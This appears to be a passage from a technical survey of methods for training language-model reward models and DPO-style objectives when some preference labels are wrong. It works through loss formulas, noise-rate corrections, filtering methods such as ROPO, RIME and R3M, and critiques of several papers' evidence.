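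Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) based its target margins on human ratings. Annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure", and the reward model's loss required a wider margin for stronger ratings. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the reported gain, which is that the margin term can make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses are easy to tell apart. Llama 2's reward models were already most accurate on those pairs, which probably also have the fewest doubtful labels. The result therefore supports using target margins to learn how strong a preference is, but it is weak evidence that they protect against labeling errors.

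Ratings should help when raters know they are unsure, since a hesitant choice gets a small target, but they fail when a rater is confident and wrong. Someone who prefers a polished but false answer may well call it significantly better, and the mislabeled pair then gets the largest target in the dataset. Chittepu and colleagues add that rating scales are poorly calibrated, because two annotators who agree on the better response may still rate the size of the gap differently.

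Other researchers replaced the annotators' ratings with model scores. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts the target using the reward model's own confidence, which avoids the cost of human ratings. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses preference strength averaged over several reward models.

#### The model in training

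Sun and colleagues derive m from the model they are training. Their method, γ-PO, gives each batch a fixed total target margin and divides it among the pairs to minimize the loss, with a penalty that keeps the shares from becoming too unequal. Raising the target increases the loss least on pairs with large positive margins, so those pairs get larger targets, and pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels get smaller ones. Sun and colleagues describe this as prioritizing high-confidence pairs and suppressing noise.

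The suppression is slight on the pairs where it is most needed. In the γ-PO paper's plots, the target for a Llama 3 model runs from roughly 2.8 to 4.5. At h = −2, even the lowest target leaves a push of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for a loss with no target. At h = 5, moving from the lowest target to the highest raises the push from 0.10 to 0.38. For this model, γ-PO mostly strengthens the push from labels that match the model's ranking and does little to weaken it for labels that contradict that ranking.

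Sun and colleagues also present γ-PO as label smoothing with a separate ε for each pair, larger where the margin is small. Their theorem derives this ε by equating the values of the two losses, but training depends on the gradients. If the model mildly agrees with a label and γ-PO lowers the target, their formula gives a negative ε, which would sharpen the label instead of smoothing it. Equating the gradients gives a positive ε for such a pair, so the analogy correctly describes the gradient, though not for the reason given in the proof.

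To test the method, they reversed 10% or 20% of the labels at random and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They started from SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses a fixed target margin. The table shows the average of three benchmark win rates.

| Labels reversed | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 29.0% | 2.1 |
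| 10% | 24.9% | 26.3% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 23.1% | 24.7% | 1.6 |

γ-PO came first in all three conditions, but its lead did not grow when labels were reversed, as one would expect if the gain came from handling flips. The differences are also not much larger than the standard error of 1.4 points that Sun and colleagues report for one of the benchmarks on unaltered data. They include a comparison with "rDPO", but the formula that they print for it is the one for cDPO, and that variant's lead over SimPO did widen, from 0.2 points to 1.0.

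#### Ratings from a judge or a crowd

Kim and colleagues measure the strength of each preference using data from outside the model. For UltraFeedback they use the gap between GPT-4's ratings of the two responses, and for SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, they use the gap in net votes. Their method, Margin Matching, converts the gap into a target probability, σ(γ × gap), where γ is a scaling constant, rather than subtracting the gap from h. It then trains the model towards that probability instead of 100%. This is label smoothing with a different ε for each pair, and the margin converges to exactly γ × gap.

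In their illustration, a gap of 9 points gives a target of about 95% and a gap of 3 points about 70%. If the model contradicts both labels at h = −2, the pushes are 0.83 and 0.58, compared with 0.88 for a hard label. The size of each reduction doesn't depend on the trained model's prediction. Two responses with equal ratings get a target of 50% and a resting margin of zero, which is the right treatment for a tie. When the judge is confidently wrong, the push toward the wrong label is still nearly as strong as with a hard label.

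On MT-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 7.53 with Margin Matching and 7.40 with DPO. The difference was larger on the Reddit data. The model scored 6.84 before preference training, 6.49 after DPO and 7.23 after Margin Matching. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would explain why treating every Reddit label as certain lowered the score. The experiment can't separate flips from near-ties, because a small gap in votes could indicate either. Margin Matching also uses the vote counts, which DPO does not, so part of its advantage comes from extra information about each pair.

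#### Comparing one preference with another

Chittepu and colleagues avoid numerical ratings by asking a judge which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. The model's margin on the weaker pair then becomes the target for the stronger one. They treat this target as a constant during training, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing its ranking of the weaker pair. Because unlimited targets made training unstable, they also clip the target between zero and a maximum and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model. The judge therefore determines which pair gets a target m, and the model in training determines its size.

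The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, with comparisons derived from the dataset's own scores. With a constant target of 1, accuracy on held-out labels was 71%, the same as with plain DPO, but a reward model rated the responses above plain DPO's in 55% of cases. Targets equal to the score gaps raised this win rate to 61%, and comparing randomly chosen pairs raised it to 62%.

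Another way of sampling the comparisons made each pair the stronger one equally often. Accuracy rose to 80%, but the win rate fell to 58%. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to weak, noisy preferences. If so, agreement with held-out labels is a poor test of how well a method handles noise, because a model can increase its agreement by learning weak labels at the expense of clear ones.

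GPT-4.1-mini then compared pairs drawn from a sample of 5,000. The win rate was again 62%, against 57% for targets based on the scores. These are good results for learning how strong a preference is, but they are weaker evidence about label errors, because the reward model that judged the responses was trained on UltraFeedback and would share any bias in its labels.

A pair's strength is formally defined as the true score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. This is negative for a flip, so a flip should always count as the weaker pair. It would then receive no push from that comparison, and clipping would turn the model's negative margin on it into a harmless target of zero. But a judge who compares only the size of the quality gap would mark an obvious flip as a strong preference. The experiment based on UltraFeedback's scores could not test this, because the same scores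 determined both which response was better and by how much.

### Setting ε from the model's forecasts

*Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) uses label smoothing with an ε that depends on how reliable the model's predictions have been. The method, Confidence Aware Label Smoothing, sorts pairs into bins by the model's confidence, whichever response it favors. For each new pair, ε is the share of past labels in the same bin that contradicted the model's prediction. If 10% of labels have contradicted predictions made with about 88% confidence, the next pair with such a prediction gets ε = 0.1. A starting value, weighted as a set number of earlier observations, keeps the estimate steady at first. The method adds almost no computation, because training already produces the predictions.

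The theorem behind the algorithm concerns a single pair. Suppose raters prefer response A with true probability q, and the recorded label is one random draw. The theorem gives the ε that brings the gradient from that draw closest to the average gradient over all possible draws. If closeness is measured by squared distance, the best ε is 2q(1 − q). If only an exact match counts, it is the smaller of q and 1 − q. For q = 0.9, these values are 0.18 and 0.10, and the algorithm is meant to estimate the second.

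The theorem assumes that q is known, but most pairs have only one label, so the algorithm replaces q with an average over all pairs with similar forecasts. The theorem also doesn't account for flipped labels. Its q comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and the variation that smoothing reduces is the ordinary randomness of attentive raters.

The restriction to one pair matters even more, because smoothing adds bias to reduce variance, and averaging over a batch already reduces variance. Repeating the squared-distance calculation for a batch of 64 identical pairs with q = 0.9 lowers the best ε from 0.18 to about 0.004. Real batches contain different pairs, so they average out less noise, but the theorem's value is still clearly too high for them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is hard to extend to larger batches.

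They also calculate that, when the true preference q is above 0.5, the model's prediction settles at 1 − 2q + 2q². The ranking stays the same, but mild preferences almost disappear. A true preference of 90% becomes 82%, the same figure ordinary smoothing gave above, and 60% becomes 52%.

The method cannot single out a suspicious label, because it puts pairs at h = 2 and h = −2 in the same bin. If ε is 0.1 in that bin, the pushes are 0.02 and 0.78, as in the table for fixed smoothing. Where the model's forecasts have been more reliable, ε is smaller and a label that contradicts them gets a stronger push, such as 0.90 at h = −3 with ε = 0.05. This limits self-confirmation, since the model's confidence is never a reason to dismiss a particular label, but it also means that the push is reduced least for the pairs most likely to be flips. The method mainly affects undecided pairs, where about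 half the labels contradict the forecast, so ε approaches 0.5 and the push nearly vanishes.

The counts are most accurate during the first pass through the data, because the model makes each forecast before training on that pair. On later passes it may have memorized the flips, in which case its forecasts will agree with them and make the labels look more reliable than they are. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass and a 15-billion-parameter model for two. GPT-4 and a reward model preferred both to models trained with DPO, but the researchers did not deliberately add label errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method helps with flips. The counts would miss shared bias even on the first pass, because labels with the same bias as the model agree with its forecasts and lower ε.

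## What the mathematics says about correcting for a flip rate

Noise-rate correction explicitly assumes something about how the wrong labels arose, usually that raters flip the label of every pair with the same known probability ε. Label smoothing and target margins change the loss without making any such assumption.

### The unbiased correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived the correction for classifiers. Suppose that the correct label would give a pair the margin h. The recorded label then gives h with probability 1 − ε and −h with probability ε. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over these two outcomes equals the ordinary loss, L(h) = −log σ(h):

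(1 − ε)C(h) + εC(−h) = L(h).

The same must hold when the correct label would give −h:

(1 − ε)C(−h) + εC(h) = L(−h).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates C(−h). The left side becomes [(1 − ε)² − ε²]C(h), and the bracket equals 1 − 2ε, so

C(h) = [(1 − ε)L(h) − εL(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

Chowdhury and colleagues apply this formula to DPO and call the result robust DPO, or rDPO. It becomes simpler because L(−h) = L(h) + h for the logistic loss:

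C(h) = L(h) − εh / (1 − 2ε).

The same substitution turns the label-smoothing loss of cDPO into L(h) + εh, so smoothing penalizes a large margin, while the unbiased correction rewards one. The gradient of C is σ(h) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, smoothing shifts the ordinary gradient by +0.1 and the unbiased correction shifts it by −0.125.

The push on a single pair is thus 1.125 − σ(h), which never falls below 0.125, so a margin that has reached 10 still grows and the loss has no lower limit. On a flipped label, the push is stronger than under the standard loss. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that correct labels outnumber the flips and that the push from them is stronger too. At h = 0, with 10% flips, the average push towards the better response is 0.32 under smoothing, 0.40 under the standard loss and 0.50 under the correction, which is the value clean labels would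 give.

For a group of pairs that the model treats alike, the predicted probability settles at

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

where p is the share of recorded labels that favor response A. In the earlier example, a true preference of 80% and a flip rate of 10% produced a recorded share of 74%. The formula gives (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80, which is 80% again. If the recorded share is 90% or more, no finite margin satisfies the equation and the margin grows without limit.

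The correction recovers the strength of a preference but does not change its direction, because the corrected probability is above 50% exactly when p is. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about classifiers. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would pick the right class without a correction, so any gain in accuracy must come from learning better from limited data.

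### The cost of being right on average

An unbiased loss can still be very noisy. At ε = 0.4 and h = 0, a correct label pushes the margin by 2.5 towards the better response and a flip pushes it by 2.5 the other way. The average is the desired 0.5, but it is the small difference between two large and opposite pushes. In general, the variance of the corrected loss on one pair is

ε(1 − ε)h² / (1 − 2ε)².

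This variance is 0.14h² at ε = 0.1, 6h² at ε = 0.4 and about 25h² at ε = 0.45. Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded without moving the minimum. But it also shrinks the average gradient in proportion to the noise, so the signal is no easier to detect.

Their main theorem shows that the error in the learned parameters is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs and ε the flip rate. Matching the accuracy of clean labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

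The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that ε is known and constant, and that the starting model's responses cover all the relevant features. The error vanishes with more data only if training adjusts the weights on fixed features. For a full neural network, the bound contains a term that does not shrink.

In practice, nobody knows ε, so Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. Setting it too high makes the model overconfident, because the correction removes natural disagreement between raters as if it were error. If raters prefer A 80% of the time and never flip a label, a correction with ε = 0.1 raises the prediction to 87.5%, and one with ε = 0.2 drives the margin to infinity.

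### Forward correction

Patrini and colleagues call the method above "backward" correction, because it undoes the noise in the loss. Their alternative, forward correction, adds the noise to the model's prediction and compares the result with the recorded label. For preference pairs, this gives the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues started from before they arrived at cDPO. It simplifies to

−log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(h)].

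The forward loss follows exactly from the likelihood of the data when the flip rate is known. Its guarantee is weaker than that of the unbiased loss, which matches the clean loss on average for every model. The forward loss only has its minimum in the same place as the clean loss, and only if the network is flexible enough to reach it.

The push under forward correction has a useful interpretation. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the recorded label is right is

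w = (1 − ε)σ(h) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(h)],

and the push equals w(1 − σ(h)) − (1 − w)σ(h). This is the average of the ordinary push from the label as recorded and the ordinary push from the label reversed, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. At ε = 0.1, w is 90% for a pair with h = 0, 55% at h = −2 and 6% at h = −5. The push is strongest, at 0.5, when h is about −1.1, and it fades as the margin becomes more negative.

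Once the margin is below −2.2, the calculation gives the model's prediction more weight than the label and treats the label as more likely wrong than right, even though the method has no explicit step for detecting errors. Bayes' rule relies on the model's prediction here, so if the model is confidently wrong, correct labels are discounted too. DPO offers some protection at the start of training, when every margin is zero and all labels have equal weight. A confident error can develop later, when the model generalizes from other mislabeled pairs.

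Forward correction differs from the unbiased version only in giving less weight to pairs on which the model is confident, whether or not the model agrees with their labels. The two methods' pushes differ by a factor that is the same at h and −h, so under both methods a pair at h = −5 pushes about 8.5 times as hard as a pair at h = 5. This ratio can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here. Under the standard loss, the ratio for the same two pairs is 148.

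Forward correction doesn't prevent memorization. *Label Noise* (2023) observes that noise sets a minimum on the average loss a model can reach without memorizing, and proposes keeping the training loss from falling below it. If the clean labels are fully predictable and 10% are flipped, that minimum is 0.33. A network that memorizes every label, including the flipped ones, can reach 0.11, so a training loss well below 0.33 is a sign of memorization. Under the Bradley–Terry model the minimum is higher, because the clean labels are random too.

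### Symmetric losses

Some losses are robust to a constant flip rate without needing to know it. A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) equals a constant K. The sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(h), is an example with K = 1. Averaging a symmetric loss over flips gives

(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(h) + εK.

The average loss on the noisy labels is the clean loss multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so the same model minimizes both for any flip rate below one half.

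The drawback is that the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. For a group of pairs in which a share p of the labels favors A, the average sigmoid loss falls steadily as σ(h) rises, as long as p is above 50%. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the margin up without limit, whether the split is 51–49 or 99–1. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that the ranking is enough. They prove that a language model optimized for any reward with the correct ranking gets more true reward on average than the model it started from. This guarantee is modest because it doesn't ensure the best available trade-off between responses.

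The proof assumes unlimited data, a positive chance of seeing every possible pair, and a true reward that agrees with the majority preference on each pair. It also assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on which response is better, not on what the responses contain.

The last assumption allows for asymmetric noise, in which raters make more mistakes when the second response is better than when the first one is. Nishimori and colleagues reduce this case to a single flip rate by swapping the responses in a random half of the pairs and reversing their labels. This leaves the loss unchanged because the loss depends only on the score difference. It also makes each position equally likely to hold the better response and combines the two error rates into one. In their example, the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and raters never err on those but err half the time on the rest. The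 combined rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%.

This averaging is harmless if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content, as when an interface shuffles them, but it fails when the order carries information. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Nishimori and colleagues motivate asymmetric noise with a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. That rater mislabels every pair in which the older model did better. The average error rate might be only 20%, but it is 100% on those pairs. The theorem allows only rates below 50%, and a symmetric loss would learn the wrong ranking for those pairs.

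Both corrected losses become symmetric as the assumed flip rate approaches one half. The forward loss becomes the sigmoid loss, apart from a constant factor. The unbiased loss becomes linear in the margin, so its gradient with respect to the margin is the same for every pair.

### Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from distributionally robust optimization, which normally trains a model on the least favorable reweighting of its data within some distance of the original. Their method, Dr. DPO, has the loss

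−β′ log mean[σ(h)^(1/β′)],

where the mean runs over pairs and the constant β′ controls how far the weights can depart from equality. Each pair's ordinary push gains a factor proportional to σ(h)^(1/β′), so pairs that the model already ranks as labeled count for more. At the default of β′ = 1, the loss has the same minimum as the sigmoid loss. Smaller values suppress contradicted pairs further, and very large ones bring back DPO.

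The weights selected by Wu and colleagues' formula maximize the log-likelihood, so they are the most favorable case for the current model, although Wu and colleagues describe them as a worst case. In their example, two pairs have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1.0, and at β′ = 0.1 they receive weights of about 2 and 0. These weights are right if the second label is the flipped one.

The theorem for Dr. DPO states that its loss is, with enough data, an upper bound on the loss under an "ideal" distribution in which the rankings are correct. The bound holds for the weights that the method selects. If the second label in the example is the correct one, the ideal weights are reversed, to 0 and 2. These weights are just as far from the original data, but their loss is about 1.0, above the Dr. DPO loss of 0.17. The guarantee therefore depends on the model fitting the correctly labeled pairs best.

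Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, borrow a stricter requirement from robust statistics. As the model grows more confident that a label is wrong, the influence of that label on training should fall to zero, a property called redescending. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, is

−(1 + a)σ(h)^a + aσ(h)^(1+a),

with a = 2 by default. The push is a(1 + a)σ(h)^a(1 − σ(h))², which vanishes for strongly contradicted pairs. At a = 2 it is the same at h and −h, so the default version is a symmetric loss and, like the others, does not preserve the strength of a preference.

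Fujisawa and colleagues argue that no earlier DPO variant, including Dr. DPO, has the redescending property. However, the gradient weight that Wu and colleagues derive for Dr. DPO goes to zero as h becomes very negative. The pushes of forward correction and the sigmoid loss also go to zero.

The table compares the losses at ε = 0.1, with β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO and a = 2 for Hölder-DPO. The last column again assumes that one label in ten is flipped and that the model favors every better response by 2. Only the ratios within a row matter, since changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

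| Loss | Push at h = 2 | Push at h = −2 | Push at h = −5 | Share of push from flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 45% |
| Unbiased correction | 0.24 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 31% |
| Forward correction | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 31% |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 10% |
| Dr. DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.008 | 10% |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 10% |

Hölder-DPO also comes with an estimate of the flip rate that needs no clean labels. Writing s for σ(h), the estimate works out to

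1 − mean(s^a) × mean(s) / mean(s^(1+a)).

If the model gives every flipped label a probability near zero and all the others the same probability, the formula returns the share of flips. Fujisawa and colleagues assume something close to this, namely that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly and that, when it does, flipped labels have negligible likelihood.

Near-ties violate that assumption, and the formula then counts ordinary variation in judgment as contamination. Suppose every pair has a true score gap of 1, raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and nobody flips a label. With a = 2, a model that has learned the true scores perfectly would still give an estimate of 14%. If the margins instead grow without limit, as a symmetric loss encourages, the estimate rises to 27%, the share of labels that favor the lower-scored response.

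### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

Standard losses may already cope with many random flips when the preferences are easy to tell apart. Im and Li analyze DPO, IPO and related losses without any correction. In their setting, the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters on a sphere, one for each of two possible preferred answers. With high probability, the share of new pairs that the trained model ranks wrongly is at most

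c × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the dimension of the representations, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and c is a constant. The flip rate does not appear in this bound. It affects only the condition for the bound to hold, which is that ε stays below one half by a gap that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N) for N pairs. When the clusters are loose or close together, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which has the same dependence on ε as the sample cost of rDPO.

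The analysis covers single-token answers and an early phase of training, before the boundary between the clusters has moved far from its initial direction. It leaves out the later phase, in which networks memorize individual flips. The theorem also requires the tangent of the half-angle between the clusters to be above √24 but no greater than √(log N), which is possible only with more than 26 billion pairs. The theorem is best read as a description of how separation, sample size and flip rate interact. Im and Li's simulations with 200 to 2,000 samples follow the same pattern.

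A second theorem covers uncertainty near a tie, where a surprising label becomes more likely as the two responses get closer in quality. Im and Li convert the degree of uncertainty into an equivalent flip rate and get the same bound, except for a small adjustment that shrinks as d grows. The surprising labels fall mostly near the boundary between the clusters, so the remaining labels lie further from it and still indicate the right direction.

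They also expect the first theorem to hold when each pair has its own flip rate, with ε set to the average. This is doubtful if the rates depend on content, because the proof relies on flips canceling out in every direction except the one that separates the clusters. If raters flip labels more often when the worse response is longer, their errors all point the same way, and the boundary tilts towards favoring longer responses, however small the average rate is.

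### Why pair-dependent flip rates cannot be learned from the labels alone

A correction could in principle use a different flip rate for each pair. The difficulty is finding those rates. Let p(x) be the true probability that raters prefer response A in pair x, and ε(x) the chance that they flip the label. The probability that the recorded label favors A is

q(x) = ε(x) + (1 − 2ε(x))p(x).

Unlimited data would determine q(x) exactly, but that gives only one equation per pair for two unknowns, the true preference and ε(x). The ambiguity in the earlier 74% example therefore arises separately for every pair. For any set of true preferences that are more extreme than the recorded ones and on the same side of 50%, some choice of ε(x) fits the labels perfectly.

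If flip rates can exceed one half, the labels don't determine even the ranking of the responses. Suppose that 60% of labels favor the longer response in some type of pair. We would see the same labels if raters actually prefer the longer response 60% of the time, or if the shorter one is always better and raters choose wrongly 60% of the time.

A constant flip rate is easier to learn, but learning it still requires an assumption. Patrini and colleagues show that ε can be determined from a "perfect example", one whose clean label is certain, because when p(x) = 1 the recorded probability is 1 − ε. Their estimator uses the example on which a model trained on the noisy labels is most confident. If the clearest pair in a dataset has a true preference of only 95%, a flip rate of 10% produces a recorded probability of 86%, and the estimated flip rate is 14%. Natarajan and colleagues mention a 2013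 study by Scott and others that also treats the flip rates as unknown, but it assumes that the true distribution has a property called mutual irreducibility.

The Bradley–Terry model offers another way to estimate the flip rate, because its score gaps must add up. If three responses have true gaps of 1 between the first and second and 1 between the second and third, then with 10% flips, the recorded preferences are 68.5% for the better response in each neighboring pair and 80.5% for the first response over the third. Without flips, two neighboring preferences of 68.5% would imply 82.5% for the first over the third. The flip rate can be estimated from this 2-point difference, but detecting it would take thousands of labels, and any departure from the Bradley–Terry model would look like flips.

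Neither route works when the flip rate can vary freely from pair to pair. A perfect example reveals the rate only for pairs like itself, and the rate for easy pairs is a poor guide to the rate for hard ones, where errors are probably more common. The three-response example would have three recorded preferences and five unknowns. Patrini and colleagues note that little is known about learning under this kind of noise.

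Collecting more labels from raters with the same habits only measures q(x) more precisely. Separating p(x) from ε(x) requires outside information, such as a set of labels known to be correct or a restriction on how the flip rate can vary. Methods without such information often use the model's own prediction, σ(h), in place of p(x), which supplies the missing equation by assuming that the model is right.

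## Deciding pair by pair which labels are wrong

A correction with one flip rate adjusts every pair's loss by the same rule, without identifying which labels are wrong. Other methods try to identify individual flips, and can discard a suspicious pair, reverse its label, or neutralize it by treating it as showing no preference. Their main evidence is usually the margin h that a model gives the pair, and they differ in how they turn that margin into a decision.

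### Small losses as a sign of clean labels

Small-loss selection comes from image classification, where networks tend to fit regular patterns before exceptions. Correct labels on similar examples change the network in the same direction, so their effects add up within the first few passes through the data. A random wrong label gets little support from other examples, so the network has to memorize it separately, which takes longer. Wrong labels therefore tend to have larger losses than right ones for a while.

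Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training schedule on this pattern. In epoch T, training uses only the share

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T / 10, 1)

of each batch with the smallest losses. They set τ to the flip rate, which they assume is known. Training thus starts with nearly all the data, while the losses carry little information, and by the tenth epoch it leaves out a share equal to the flip rate.

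A network that selects its own training examples can compound its mistakes. If a mislabeled example has a small loss, the network trains on it, fits it better and selects it again. Co-teaching, a method from Han and colleagues, therefore trains two networks that start from different random weights. Each network selects the small-loss examples in a batch, and the other network trains on them. The two networks are likely to make different chance errors, and a network's selection mistakes don't directly affect its own training.

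In one test on handwritten digits, 45% of each digit's labels were changed to one particular other digit. Ordinary training then reached 57% accuracy on clean test images. MentorNet, an earlier method in which selection errors feed back into the same network, reached 81%, and co-teaching reached 88%. Forward correction scored 0.24%, far below random guessing, which suggests that its estimated error rates had swapped the right and wrong digits. When 20% of labels were changed to random other digits, forward correction reached 99% and co-teaching 97%.

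Preference pairs resemble the harder of these tests because, with only two classes, an error can produce only one wrong label. At a flip rate of 45%, correct labels outnumber flipped ones by only 55 to 45.

Collaborative reward modeling applies the same exchange to preference data, with two reward models that select pairs for each other. This can filter out errors that one model makes by chance. It does little to correct a bias that the raters share, because both models will learn it early.

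### Selecting preference pairs by their loss

For preference pairs, keeping the smallest losses means keeping the labels to which the model gives the highest probability. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses a formal version of this idea, trimmed maximum likelihood. The method drops a share ε of the comparisons, choosing the reward parameters and the retained pairs together to maximize the likelihood of the retained labels.

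Honest labels can also have large losses. Suppose that every pair has a true score gap of 1 and nobody flips a label, so 27% of labels favor the lower-scored response. If a developer trims the 20% of pairs with the largest losses, all the trimmed pairs come from this 27%, and only 9% of the remaining labels favor the lower-scored response. A model fitted to the remaining pairs would estimate the gap at 2.4 instead of 1.

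#### ROPO

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO losses can also be a poor way to rank pairs by how suspicious they are. If raters prefer the better response 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flips, ordinary training ends up giving a label for the better response a probability of 54% and a label against it 46%. Errors of just over 4 points in the model's predictions can put the two losses in the wrong order, and selection happens midway through training, when larger errors are likely.

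ROPO uses a loss that separates the two groups more widely, by adding the sigmoid loss to DPO's:

[4α / (1 + α)²] × [−log σ(h) + ασ(−h)].

With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the push peaks at 1 near h = 0 and falls to 0.59 at h = −2 and 0.27 at h = −5. Liang and colleagues compared the DPO and ROPO losses on a summarization dataset with some labels deliberately flipped. Flipped pairs made up about 34% of the top fifth by DPO loss and 60% of the top fifth by ROPO loss. The drawback of this separation is that the sigmoid part drives a 60% preference towards certainty, so the honest labels of the other 40% also have large losses.

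ROPO alternates between training with this loss and filtering. The filtering step gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, with the sum of the weights fixed. Liang and colleagues prove that the optimal weights are all 0 or 1, so the method discards a preset share of pairs, those with the largest losses, and keeps the rest at full weight. They recommend discarding 20%, but acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too many pairs or too few.

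ROPO never reverses the label of a discarded pair, but it keeps the prompt by having the model write new responses to it. It pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, always labels the original as better, and adds only the pair with the smallest loss to the training data. The new label therefore rests on an assumption, and the selection favors the pair whose label the model already fits best.

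#### RIME

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also allows reversals. It trains simulated robots from comparisons of short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, and sorts the comparisons with two thresholds on the loss.

The lower threshold comes from a simple bound. If every correctly labeled pair has a loss of at most ρ, the model gives the better clip a probability of at least e^(−ρ). A flipped label then has a probability of at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so its loss is at least

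−log(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If the model's loss on a pair's correct label is at most ρ = 0.1, its loss on the flipped label is at least 2.35. RIME keeps pairs whose loss is below a threshold based on this bound. The threshold includes an allowance for unstable losses, and this allowance shrinks during training. RIME reverses labels whose loss is above about 6.9, which means the model gives the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand. It leaves out the pairs in between.

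The bound is useful only if clean labels are highly predictable. This is true in the main experiments, where a scripted teacher prefers the clip with the higher true reward before the researchers add errors. Human labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model are less predictable. At a true reward gap of 1, a clean label can have a loss of 1.31 even under a perfect model. With ρ = 1.31, the lower bound on the loss of flipped labels drops to 0.31, so the loss ranges of clean and flipped labels overlap.

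Cheng and colleagues also try to limit the buildup of selection errors by training the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states before they train it on preferences. This gives the model a more informative starting point than random weights, but a state's novelty may have little to do with what raters prefer.

### R3M's offset for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every pair and give each one an adjustable offset δ that can account for a surprising label. Their method, R3M, minimizes

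−log σ(h + δ) + λ|δ|

for each pair, where λ sets the price of an offset. For a given margin, the best offset is

δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − h, 0).

This lifts any margin below log(1/λ − 1) to that value, so R3M in effect caps the ordinary push on a pair, 1 − σ(h), at λ. With λ = 0.1, pairs at h = 2, h = −2 and h = −5 all get a push of 0.1. In the running example with one flip in ten, the flips supply 10% of the total push, the same share as under the sigmoid loss. But under the sigmoid loss the push fades as the contradiction grows, while R3M's stays at the cap. R3M doesn't discard, reverse or neutralize any pair.

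The offsets are also a poor guide to which labels are wrong. With λ = 0.1, every pair with a margin below 2.2 gets an offset, including many pairs that the model ranks the same way as their labels.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the error in the learned rewards vanishes with more data if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. In real data, the share of wrong labels probably stays about the same as the dataset grows, in which case their bound does not shrink to zero. The theorem also sets λ = 1/n for n pairs, in an objective that averages the losses but sums the penalties. For a single pair, this is equivalent to a penalty weight of 1 in the formula above, which makes the best offset always zero. The bound therefore applies to ordinary training without offsets, so it is not evidence that offsets help.

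### RE-PO and FA-DPO

RE-PO and FA-DPO both build on forward correction but let the flip rate vary within a dataset. RE-PO estimates a separate rate for each annotator, and FA-DPO predicts a rate for each pair from the pair's features.

#### Reliability by annotator

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats whether each label is right as a hidden variable and uses expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting models with such variables. The expectation step computes w, the probability that a label is right, with the same formula as forward correction and ε = 1 − η, where η is the annotator's reliability. The maximization step trains the language model with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite one. It also sets each annotator's η to the average w of their labels. In practice, RE-PO updates η as a running average after each batch, starting from 0.9 in the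 main experiments.

In the DPO version, the push is w − σ(h), as in forward correction. When a dataset doesn't identify its annotators, as with the UltraFeedback data in their main experiments, Cao and colleagues treat all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. In that case, RE-PO is forward correction with a flip rate estimated during training.

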